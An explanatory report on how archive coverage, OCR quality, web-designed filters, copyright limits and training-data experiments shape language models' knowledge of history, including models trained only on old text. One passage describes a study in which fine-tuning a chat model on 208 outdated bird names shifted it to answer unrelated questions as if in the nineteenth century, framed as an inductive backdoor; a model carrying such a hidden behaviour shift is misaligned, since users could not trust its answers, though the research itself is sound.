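*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger mixture of about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. It includes government documents, scientific papers and computer code. Old books and newspapers make up 886 billion tokens, or 44% of the total.

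| | Institutional Books | Institutional Newspapers | Common Corpus, books and newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 242 billion | 16.3 billion | 886 billion |
| Source | One university library | One city library | Many libraries, mostly in the US and EU |
| Period | Mostly 1820–1920 | 1795–1930 | Mostly 18th and 19th centuries |
| Largest languages | English 44%, German 17%, French 14% | English 98% | English 55%, French 23%, German 9% |

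The token counts are only roughly comparable, because models divide text into tokens in different ways. The full Harvard collection comes to between 248 and 311 billion tokens, depending on the model. The language shares for Common Corpus come from adding up the sizes of its subsets, a few of which mix languages.

English, French and German account for about 87% of the old books and newspapers in Common Corpus, compared with 75% at Harvard, even though Common Corpus draws on many libraries. Its largest source is Chronicling America, the free collection of American newspapers, with 199 billion tokens. The Latin subset, at 27 billion tokens, is bigger than the Polish, Russian, Portuguese, Greek, Dutch and Arabic subsets put together. Apart from a collection of New Zealand newspapers, the team took cultural material only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, because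 it relied partly on those institutions to establish that the works were out of copyright.

Because of caution about copyright, coverage of some languages also ends decades earlier than that of others. In much of Europe copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and for many subsets the team could not work out when every author had died. It therefore kept only titles from before 1884 in the Polish, Portuguese, Italian, Czech, Danish and Serbian subsets, among others. The American newspapers run to 1963 and the German ones to 1957, so a model trained on these subsets would have American and German newspapers on the outbreak of the First World War, but no Serbian ones. A separate set of European newspapers in at least 40 languages, which runs to 1990, may fill some of this gap, but it holds only 21 billion tokens.

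### From scans to usable text

Token counts also overstate how much a model can learn from poorly transcribed pages. According to The Daily Pac's *Meet talkie 1930 13b open weight llm* (2026), the makers of talkie found that training on text from conventional OCR was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. If the same held elsewhere, a model would learn much less from a region whose pages went through old OCR than the region's token count implies.

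Researchers can rarely measure OCR quality directly across a million books, since nobody has correct transcriptions to compare with, so they use indirect scores. Google supplied one for each Harvard volume, and the average is 88.4 out of 100. Cargnelutti and colleagues calculated a second score with OCRoscope, a program from the makers of Common Corpus, and got an average of 88.2. But for books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, the two scores differ by about 10 points, and the team could not fully explain why. So even in the best-documented corpus, it is uncertain how text quality changes between periods.

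OCRoscope first identifies the language of a whole document. It then checks whether a language detector still recognises that language in each run of seven words. The score is the share of runs that pass. A French news report from 1793, full of broken words, scored 59%, whereas the French National Library's own estimate was 85%.

The detector supports only about 80 languages, while the Harvard volumes have about 250 main languages. A perfectly transcribed page in an unsupported language could therefore get a low score, and corpus builders who drop everything below a threshold would discard it as noise. For TypewriterLM, the threshold for Harvard's books was 92, above the average on either measure.

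Script and type make a large difference too, and training a program on similar material doesn't always help. One program built for eighteenth-century Russian print had an error rate of 2.4% on its makers' own pages. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* reports that its rate on other Russian books of the same century was 26.9%. The study's 1.83% rate came from a program trained on pages from the collection being tested, so a library starting on a new collection should expect a higher rate. Faded ink, stained paper and worn type add further errors, because software can mistake a blotch for an accent.

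Some material is lost even when the software reads every character correctly, because plain text represents the layout of tables, maps and sheet music poorly. Among Harvard's English volumes, those consisting mainly of tables, graphs and sheet music had the worst results. Price lists and statistics may be the most affected. In the Boston newspapers, the software put 81% of the blocks in exactly the right place in the reading order.

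Efforts to clean up OCR text tend to favour languages that already have plenty of it. Cargnelutti and colleagues wrote a program that rejoins hyphenated words and removes page numbers, but they ran it only on books in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, about 81% of the collection. Books in other languages kept their original OCR text.

Langlais and colleagues went further with OCRonos, a language model that corrects OCR errors. They report that it rarely changes a correct word but may rewrite very damaged passages instead of correcting them. Some sentences in Common Corpus may therefore be plausible modern reconstructions that differ from the printed originals. These may be better than gibberish for training a chatbot, but they could leak modern information into a historical language model because a model trained on modern text wrote them.

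### Filters made for modern prose

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a common type of quality filter. Corpus builders choose a set of documents they regard as good, train a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages, score every page by how closely it resembles the good set, and keep the top share. The results depend heavily on which documents they choose. For one of the filters in *GneissWeb* (2025), the good examples were instructions paired with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A sermon from 1850 resembles neither, so the filter could give it a low score even if it was transcribed accurately.

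Other builders use a language model to grade each page. The grading instructions in *TBDFiltering* (2026) give 40% of the weight to language, 40% to knowledge and 20% to safety, and pages lose marks for spelling errors, pseudoscience and hate speech. A filter like this would favour later writing about the past over writing from the past. For example, a medical handbook from 1840 that recommends bloodletting could lose marks for pseudoscience, while a modern essay on the history of bloodletting would gain marks for historical analysis.

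Requiring documents to pass several tests at once removes a lot of text. *CuraWeb* (2026) dropped any document that fell below the threshold for writing, coherence, completeness or safety, which cut 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. A scanned newspaper column that breaks off mid-article could fail on completeness alone.

All these filters were designed for web pages, and their makers do not report how the filters treat scanned print, so the harm to old prose is an inference. Corpus builders who care about old books often process them separately, as Langlais and colleagues did. The risk is greatest when scanned text goes through a general web filter with the rest of the corpus.

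The evidence on toxicity filters, which remove hateful or violent text, is more direct. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier trained on web text on a sample of old books and newspapers. It tended to score passages with many capital letters as more toxic, and it was oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". Lists of banned words can also flag harmless text. In one set of historical newspapers, a word that such lists commonly ban as an insult always referred to a female dog or other animal.

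Arnett and colleagues responded by building a classifier for old text, which Langlais and colleagues then used on Common Corpus. People rated only 15 passages. The team used these ratings to write instructions for a language model, which labelled about two million more on a scale from 0 to 3. The labels cover bias by race or origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and disability, as well as violence. For each kind of bias, generally less than 5% of texts scored above zero. Violence scored higher because the model flagged almost any description of a violent event, presumably including ordinary war reporting.

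The plan was to keep mildly offensive passages with a warning and to rewrite the worst in a "detoxified" form. A model trained on racist editorials may repeat them, which is a good reason to do something about them. But a model that learned about 1900 from cleaned-up editorials could badly underestimate how openly newspapers defended racism. It might then judge the people of the time, including those who opposed racism, by a false picture of what was normal. Keeping the originals with a date and a warning would avoid that problem but leave more harmful language in the training text.

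### When a language model does the transcribing

Many newer OCR systems are language models that accept images. They make far fewer mistakes than older software, but their mistakes are harder to notice. In the 2025 study of Russian books, Maria Levchenko gave twelve such models 1,029 pages from 428 eighteenth-century volumes that had never been online. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 3.36% of characters wrong on average, less than a sixth of Tesseract's rate. On individual documents, Gemini's rate ranged from 0.14% to almost 21%.

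Models handle old spelling worse than the averages suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly 10% of the period-specific letters wrong. Some models replaced old forms with modern ones, which Levchenko (2025), in *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, calls a "modernization trap". Others made the text look too old. GPT-4o inserted archaic letters in 59% of files, although Peter the Great's reforms had removed those letters from this kind of print decades before the books appeared. Levchenko suggests that models learn from a mixture of undated Russian texts, and so treat any archaic letter as a sign of "old" writing. This is plausible, but Levchenko could not test it because the companies do not release their training data.

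Chat models made transcripts worse when asked to correct them without seeing the page, because they tended to rewrite the text fluently instead of making small edits. The models in these tests are now well over a year old, and current ones may do better. The errors are minor for most purposes, since a wrong letter seldom changes the meaning of a sentence about a harvest. But a model trained on many such transcripts would misrepresent how people wrote in 1780, and historians who date a text by its spelling could be misled.

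*The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year of reading the registers of Havana's royal prison with an AI model. The model was quick and mostly accurate, and it seldom invented anything. Its typical mistake was to leave something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line recording a prisoner's death. Omissions are more serious than inventions because readers can catch an invented detail by checking it against the page, but have no reason to check for a line they don't know is missing.

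These omissions wouldn't cancel out over thousands of entries. If the model tends to miss notes about deaths, a count based on its transcripts would make the prison look safer than it was. Sanjurjo gives no error rate, so the size of the effect is unclear, and the model's biases on Spanish colonial records remain largely unmeasured. To guard against such errors, the project has each page read twice, independently, and records what was on the page separately from what someone inferred. Historians make any decision that would change the meaning of a record. This process is slow, so corpus builders with millions of pages are unlikely to copy it.

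### How far cheap transcription widens the record

Cost is now less of an obstacle to extracting text from collections that have already been scanned. Cargnelutti and colleagues estimate that processing the Boston newspapers would cost about $25,000 on rented computers, or less than two cents a page. Producing the same amount of text with a leading commercial model would have cost between $250,000 and $800,000. AI companies have a direct interest in this work, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta were among its funders.

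Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) traces much of the recent progress in transcription to AI developers who had used up the text available on the web and turned to paper documents for more. Many companies now release transcription models openly, so an archive can run one on its own machines without paying for every page. But the output is often designed for training models, and most historians would get more use from a searchable archive.

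The benefits are uneven. The Boston system was trained on Boston's newspapers, and its makers expect it to perform poorly on newspapers that look very different. The version of Surya that Levchenko tested got 46% of characters wrong on the Russian books, even though this small OCR model seems ideal for a poor archive because it can run on modest hardware.

Cheap transcription also doesn't help with pages that nobody has photographed. The Havana registers exist as images because Yaimara Izaguirre, a historian at the University of Havana, photographed them page by page in a country with power cuts lasting days. In the invented example of two regions, only 6 of region B's 1,000 newspaper titles had been scanned, and 1.8 reached the corpus. Raising the share of readable scans from 60% to 90% would increase that to 2.7, while region A would still have 86. For now, cheap transcription probably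 helps large libraries most, because they have millions of badly transcribed scans, mostly in languages that models already handle well.

### What the leading developers use

The open corpora described so far are at most a small part of what the best-known chatbots learn from. Some teams, such as the makers of Olmo 3, publish their training data, but the leading companies mostly don't. Outsiders have to learn about those companies' data from lawsuits and occasional remarks in technical papers.

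Court records have revealed more about Anthropic than about other AI developers. *Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models* (Edwards, 2025) reports that in February 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Le360's *Project Panama* reports that the company bought millions of printed books from distributors and second-hand suppliers. Workers cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. An internal document quoted in Euronews' *Project Panama* (2026) shows that the company wanted to keep the work secret.

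Landymore reports in *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted* that Anthropic also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' legal claims over pirated copies. Other developers have used pirated books too. Langlais and colleagues note that many models were trained on Books3, a collection that went offline in 2023 after an anti-piracy group demanded its removal.

The records don't break down Anthropic's books by date, language or subject. Books bought in bulk from distributors and second-hand dealers are probably mostly modern titles that sold well enough to stay in circulation. Two million books of 120,000 tokens each would contain as many tokens as all of Institutional Books. Such a library would add many recent works of history but few old newspapers or local records. It could improve a model's knowledge of the past while tying its judgment more closely to what modern publishers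 chose to print.

Size is another reason not to treat public-domain collections as a substitute for these hidden corpora. Langlais and colleagues report that recent models with published training sizes, such as DeepSeek v3 and Qwen 3, trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Institutional Books, if included once, would make up 0.7% to 1.7% of that, and the old books and newspapers in Common Corpus would make up 2.5% to 6.3%. A developer could repeat these texts to give them more weight, or leave them out.

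Ordinary web crawls also pick up little of this material. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. A skew in Harvard's books or Boston's newspapers is therefore firm evidence about models known to use them, such as talkie, which was trained partly on Institutional Books, but only weak evidence about commercial chatbots.

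### Archives and publishers that block crawlers

Modern text is also becoming harder to collect, because many websites now try to keep out crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of C4, the web corpus filtered with a list of "bad words". Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, and websites had fully blocked 5%. These restrictions disproportionately affected the best-maintained sources. The figures are two years old and concern web pages, so they don't show how much historical material is off limits.

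Publishers usually block crawlers to protect their income. *The New York Times*, for example, has sued OpenAI for training on its articles. Archives and other free sites often block crawlers because heavy automated traffic can slow the sites down or knock them offline. According to Langlais and colleagues, some projects devoted to free access to knowledge have added protections that also make their sites harder for ordinary readers to use. Text can also be missing from a corpus because a server refuses downloads for some other reason, as with the Polish newspapers missing from Kocur's corpus.

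Blocking affects developers unequally. A company that copied a site before the block, or can afford a licence, can still use the text. A university team that wants to publish its corpus usually has neither option. The models that outsiders can inspect may therefore be trained on less text from recent decades than the commercial models most people use.

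## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

Researchers can find out what a model would have learned from text missing from its corpus by training similar models on different text and asking them the same questions. An inventory of the corpus can't show this. If nothing else differs between the models, the text must account for any difference in their answers. Most of these experiments concern facts, which are easy to add, delete and test for.

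### Counting mentions

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared how well models answered trivia questions with how often their training text covered the answers. The "long tail" is the many facts that each appear only rarely. A later survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), includes historical and cultural facts with little digital presence in the long tail.

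The team ran software over 2.1 terabytes of training text to identify the people, places and things named in each document. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, the team counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. This test is crude, as the team found when it read one document that counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some related information.

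The number of relevant documents in the training corpus still predicted accuracy well. The largest version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its corpus contained around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when it contained around 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

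To test whether having more relevant documents in the training data makes a model answer more accurately, the team trained one model on C4 and another on C4 with every relevant document removed for a sample of questions. The sample had 100 questions at each level of document frequency, and the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably explains a little of the drop.

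The two models hardly differed on questions with few relevant documents, because the first was already bad at them. Deleting an archive to test its value may therefore show little. If only one newspaper covered a strike, removing that newspaper might change nothing measurable, since the model may never have learned about the strike from it.

Collecting more of the same kind of text may not help much either, because facts that are rare in one general corpus tend to be rare in others. When the same questions were ranked by how many relevant documents each had, the rankings were very similar across five corpora, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

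### How a model learns a fact and loses it again

At each step of pretraining, the training program takes a batch of text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make that text more probable. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied this process in partly trained OLMo models, the predecessors of Olmo 3. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and after every step measured the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or reworded each time.

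Each insertion raised the probability of the right answer, which then fell as the model trained on other text. The fall slowed over time, so the model lost about as much of the gain between steps 100 and 200 after an insertion as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. When the passage appeared again, the new gain added to what remained of the old one. If a fact appears often enough, the right answer becomes more probable than any alternative, and the model starts to give it.

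A model may never learn a fact that its training data rarely mentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that what a model gains from one mention fades completely after 10,000 steps. If a governor is mentioned every 1,000 steps, the model retains something from about ten mentions at any time. If a village headman is mentioned every 20,000 steps, it retains something from one mention at most, and half the time from none. Longer training doesn't help the model learn about the headman, because the mentions remain just as far apart. Chang and colleagues use "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between mentions at which a model can still learn a fact. They estimated it from the rate of fading rather than observing it directly.

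Varied wording matters as well as repetition. Exact copies produced bigger immediate gains than reworded passages, but those gains generally faded faster, and by the end of the experiment the two had about the same effect. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models later trained to answer questions could recall a fact only if it had appeared in several wordings during pretraining. Ten newspapers that copied one report may therefore teach a model less than ten independent accounts, and a region with one surviving gazette would provide little repetition or variety.

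A fact's share of the training text can also matter more than the number of times it appears. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mixture, but about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 200 times. For a smaller model, 3,000 appearances weren't enough to raise accuracy.

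Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Training reduces a model's average error, and a small model can reduce it most by storing patterns that are common in web text. It stores biographies only once they are frequent enough. The transition was so sharp partly because the biographies were all alike. It would probably be more gradual in real collections, which mix easy and difficult material.

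In one test, removing almost half of the biographies from the training data so that the rest appeared more often raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%. By the same logic, a model trained once on each of thousands of small archives could end up with less local knowledge than a model trained repeatedly on a few of them, although someone would have to choose which archives to drop.

Another remedy avoids that choice. The team supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with short lines giving a person's name, birth date and occupation. When these lines came to 30% of the length of the original text, a model learned about 20 times as many facts. Archive catalogues already contain similar entries, so adding them to training text might be a simple way to make obscure people easier to recall.

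### Whether larger models close the gap

Kandpal and colleagues found that performance on rare questions improved only slowly as models grew. They projected that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as it had, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That projection extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, and later experiments are more encouraging.

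Gu and colleagues estimated the lowest frequency at which models of different sizes could learn a fact. In their mixture of biographies and web text, this threshold *f* fell with the number of parameters *M* approximately as

*f* ∝ 1 / *M*^1.15

A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts that were about 14 times rarer. Three families of openly released models showed the same general pattern, though with different slopes, when the team used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common a fact was.

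*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In simple simulated models, a small model briefly learned a rare task, then lost it because training on common tasks overwrote it. A larger model had room to learn the common tasks thoroughly, so further training on them changed little and the rare task survived until it next appeared. The team also added new tasks to the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex. These experiments tested tasks rather than facts, but the explanation fits the forgetting that Chang and colleagues saw.

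Evidence from finished models is correlational but covers a wider range of sizes. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked about 8,900 of them. A model's size and the number of works published on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality among 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their formula is an S-shaped curve:

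quality = σ(α log *P* + β log *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of works on the topic, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The slope of such a curve is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the quality score, so a given difference in coverage changes the score most when *q* is 0.5. At 0.9 the effect is about a third as large (0.09 compared with 0.25). If the formula holds, adding parameters first widens the gap between well-covered and obscure topics and then narrows it.

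Progress so far has not removed the gap. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites studies in which larger models still did significantly worse on rare knowledge than on common knowledge. Developers can also lose rare facts through other choices without noticing. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained very small models on web text that included biographies of 20,000 invented people, each of whom appeared between 1 and 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. When Lu and Zhang switched to less precise arithmetic, which takes less computing power, the models needed about 1.5 times as many mentions to reach the same recall, but average prediction error, which developers usually watch, rose by only about 2%.

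Retrieval makes models less dependent on their training data. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, questions about rare facts were no longer harder than questions about common ones. Paragraphs found by an ordinary search program also helped, most of all with rare facts, but the program was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for those.

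### Facts stated in another language

A model whose only training text about a strike comes from an English encyclopedia may be unable to answer questions about the strike in the strikers' language.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much a mention in one language helps a model answer in another. They invented 2,048 facts and planted each of them 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in one language and, separately, in a second. They then fitted

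accuracy in A = α + β_A × (mentions in A) + β_B × (mentions in B)

and took the ratio β_B / β_A as the value of a foreign mention. For English and Arabic, in a model with 360 million parameters, it was 0.9%, which means that a fact needed over 100 mentions in one language to gain as much as from a single mention in the other. English and Russian did little better, at 1.9%. At 7 billion parameters the ratio was 5.9%, or about 17 foreign mentions for every native one.

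This separation occurred even without differences in grammar or culture. When the team trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each used its own set of tokens, knowledge still didn't pass between them. Translating Arabic word by word into English tokens during training raised the ratio to as much as 12.6%.

Other evidence suggests more sharing between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo-7B through its training and found that a fact's frequency was the main influence on recall in every language. But the model also recalled some facts that were rare in a non-English language, mostly through transfer from English and especially when the fact involved names. Names often look the same in languages that share an alphabet, so those languages can use the same tokens for them. This fits the finding by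 Gaber and colleagues.

The experiment that most closely resembles an archive gap uses real facts. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) started with a small English model and continued its pretraining on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text. In one of several versions of this text, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. Each question offered one right answer and four plausible wrong ones. A model trained on no Persian web text got 26.0% right.

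| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences on other matters | 7.8% | 47.2% |

English text made up for some of the loss, but only for famous subjects. When the third model knew a globally prominent fact in English, it also got it right in Persian 41.5% of the time. For facts about Persian history and culture, the figure was 25.0%, no better than for the model without Persian text. The typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English corpus, compared with about 196,000 times for a globally prominent one. English text is therefore a poor substitute for the local knowledge that a missing Persian archive would contain. This result comes from one pair of languages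 with different scripts and a model with only 572 million parameters.

### How far this carries over to real archives

In the last two rows of the table, losing 8% of the text at random did no measurable harm, while losing a similar amount that included every mention of certain people and places did a lot of harm. A library that skips every tenth issue of every newspaper may therefore do less damage to a model's knowledge than one that scans 90% of its titles in full but leaves out the only paper from one district.

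Experiments that change the training data show that scarcity can affect a model, but they can't show how much real scanning gaps affect it. A planted fact appears only where the researchers put it, and a deleted subject disappears completely. Most real gaps are partial, because modern books and websites repeat some of what the unscanned pages contain.

The curve from Kandpal and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much depends on this overlap. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points as the number of relevant documents grew from 10 to 10,000, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. If the rise was steady, adding *k* scanned documents about a fact that already had *n* would raise accuracy by

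10 × log₁₀((*n* + *k*) / *n*) percentage points

Suppose a library scans 50 newspaper reports of an event. Accuracy rises by about 8 points if the corpus already had ten documents about the event, but by only about 0.02 points if it had 10,000. How much the scans could help a model thus depends on what historians and journalists had already written. The formula describes an old model and is unreliable for events with fewer than ten documents, where the extra mentions might still be too few to learn from. To apply it to a current chatbot, researchers would also need to count *n* in the training text, which the leading companies keep secret.

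### Norway's books and newspapers

Researchers in Norway withheld real publications, rather than isolated facts, from a model's training data. The National Library of Norway has digitized almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country, so the main barrier to training on them is copyright. When publishers' organizations asked for compensation, the government told the library to find out what the publishers' works contributed to language models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

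Researchers built a base corpus of 40 billion words from web pages, government reports, out-of-copyright books and newspapers, and other freely usable text. An extended corpus of 82 billion words added copyrighted books and newspapers, along with more foreign-language text to keep the balance of languages the same. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each corpus for the same number of steps. They then made nine more versions of the base model by training it for 10,000 further steps on different selections of the copyrighted material. Including variants that started from an existing model or received extra instruction training, they tested 17 models on 28 tasks in Norwegian, from quizzes to summarizing.

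| Text added to the base corpus | Words added | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the extended corpus | 42.0 billion | +6.7% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.4% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.5% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.2% |
| Fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.4% |

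Newspapers did about twice as well as nonfiction books, despite containing fewer words. Fiction lowered the average score but made the model's writing more varied, which counted in few of the tests. The base model did not get the 10,000 extra training steps, so some of the gain in the lower rows may come from longer training. Comparisons among those rows are fairer because those models all had the same number of extra steps.

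The advantage almost disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of training from scratch. The version without the copyrighted material even ranked first on world knowledge. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B had already been trained on so much text that more made little difference, or that its undisclosed training data already included similar material. Training the models to follow instructions also narrowed the gap.

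The second comparison is more realistic for most users, since commercial chatbots are also trained on huge mixtures. It suggests that leaving out one country's recent newspapers may hardly affect a large model's average score. But a model could do much worse on a local subject with little change in its average over 28 tasks, and the tests included no questions about particular towns or decades. The base corpus also contained the out-of-copyright press, so the experiment doesn't show how leaving out nineteenth-century newspapers would affect a model.

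### Adding neglected text later

Developers who find a gap can continue pretraining a finished model on the missing material instead of starting again. In the Persian experiment, this raised accuracy in Persian from 26.0% to 46.6%, while accuracy in English fell only from 55.2% to 52.6%. Mixing some English into the new text probably helped limit the loss. A model trained from scratch on the same Persian text reached 35.0%, so starting from the English model helped, even though few individual facts transferred between the languages. But enough text is hard to find. Most of the languages in Harvard's scanned books have less than a billion tokens each, compared with the 60.5 billion that Oji and colleagues used.

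Historical text has a similar effect on a small scale. In *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better*, Beelen and van Strien (2022) took DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words, and trained it further on nineteenth-century British newspapers. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 354 to 33. They point out that some of this improvement may reflect familiarity with OCR errors rather than with Victorian English.

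The researchers mainly tested whether it helps to tell the model where a text comes from. They put the year of publication, the newspaper's politics, or a combination of year, politics and place in front of each passage. The model then adjusted its predictions to the label. In a sentence about a monarch's "Majesty", it filled the gap with "her" when the label was 1860 and "his" when it was 1810. It could also guess the year of an undated passage, with an average error of about six years in the best version, compared with 14 for always guessing the most common year.

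The gains in general quality were small. Adding the year reduced perplexity from 33 to 31. In a test of identifying a newspaper's politics, accuracy was 80.0% for the original DistilBERT, 82.8% after training on old newspapers, and at most 83.3% with labels. Radical papers, a small minority of the collection, seem to have been harder to predict than others, and adding the year reduced this extra difficulty by about 7.5%. So labels did not make up for a shortage of text, but they take almost no extra work where librarians have already recorded the details, and they let a user ask for a particular period.

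Further training of this kind leaves a model's modern knowledge in place. *A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, which avoids this problem because it was trained only on old text from the start.

### From facts to judgment

Experiments on judgment, such as evaluating a policy, need different methods from experiments on recall, such as naming a birthplace. Some researchers use text from state-controlled media. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a modern chat model, by training it further on a small set of 208 examples. Each example asked for a species of bird and gave an outdated name from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America*, a work of the 1830s, as the answer.

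After training on the old names of birds, the model answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. When asked about recent inventions, for example, it might mention the electric telegraph. It gave such answers to the researchers' test questions roughly 60% of the time. Training on the modern names of the same birds did not have this effect, so the old names must have caused it.

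The bird names contain no information about telegraphs, so the model must have learned about the nineteenth century in pretraining, and the fine-tuning made it answer from that period by default. This supports the idea that a narrow set of old texts can shift a model's answers on unrelated subjects, including its opinions. But the experiment is a weak guide to how uneven archives affect models, because nobody had removed any historical text from the training data, and a few hundred consistent examples at the end of training can have far more influence than the same examples scattered through trillions of tokens.

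A closer test of how archives affect judgment would start with two copies of the same model. Researchers would continue pretraining one copy on a colonial governor's correspondence and the other on an equal amount of petitions from the people the governor ruled. They would then ask both models for advice about a famine or a tax that neither set of papers mentions. If the advice differed, the papers would have to be the cause, because the models would have the same web text and later training.

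## Models trained only on old texts

Historical language models allow a purer test because their knowledge and assumptions must come from their old texts, later writing that leaked into the training data, or the post-training that trained them to converse. Most of these models are in English, but Kocur built several in Polish, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one in classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840.

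### Building TypewriterLM

TypewriterLM, which researchers from Waterloo, Oxford and other universities released in June 2026, is among the best documented of these models. According to *A Language Model from 1913*, 97.7% of its 54 billion training tokens come from Harvard's scanned books, which emphasize law, religion and European scholarship. The British Library's books add 1.7% and parliamentary debates 0.36%. Records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, make up only 0.07%, although trials are one of the few places where the spoken words of servants and labourers reached print. The corpus covers 1700 to 1913, and most of the text is from the nineteenth century.

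The team removed library stamps, donors' notes, web addresses and other later additions. It also dropped any paragraph shorter than 100 characters from Harvard's books, which removed a lot of OCR debris and presumably a lot of dialogue from novels. The team then built a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because an existing one would have brought in modern vocabulary. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.6 passes through the corpus.

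After pretraining, a model can only continue a text. Developers usually teach it to answer questions with examples that modern people or modern models wrote, and these would bring in modern ideas. The TypewriterLM team tied each example answer to an old passage. If *V(p)* is the set of words in passage *p*, and *A* is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", an answer was acceptable only if all of its words belonged to

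*V(p)* ∪ *A*

A program discarded every answer that broke this rule, but allowed small differences such as word endings and OCR errors. Numbers also had to appear in the passage.

The smaller of two training sets had 1,000 such answers. Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions, and people checked them. The team added 30 dialogues, half of them from debates in Parliament between 1853 and 1864, with politicians' speeches as the answers. For the larger set, the team trained TypewriterLM to write questions for old answers, producing 287,860 pairs. Modern models still judged which pairs were good enough to keep, so modern taste could influence the selection even though the words were old.

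### Surprise at later events

To check whether the cutoff held, the team took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how improbable each model found the description and the year. The measure is

bits per byte = −ln *P* / (ln 2 × *n*)

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the text and *n* is the text's length in bytes. In English a byte is usually one letter. Dividing by length allows a fair comparison between long and short descriptions, and between models that divide text into tokens differently.

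TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones, which correspond to average probabilities of about 42% and 33% per letter, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model that had probably seen text about nearly all of the events, showed no such rise. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) had earlier reported a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from *The New York Times*. The model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its prediction error rose after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

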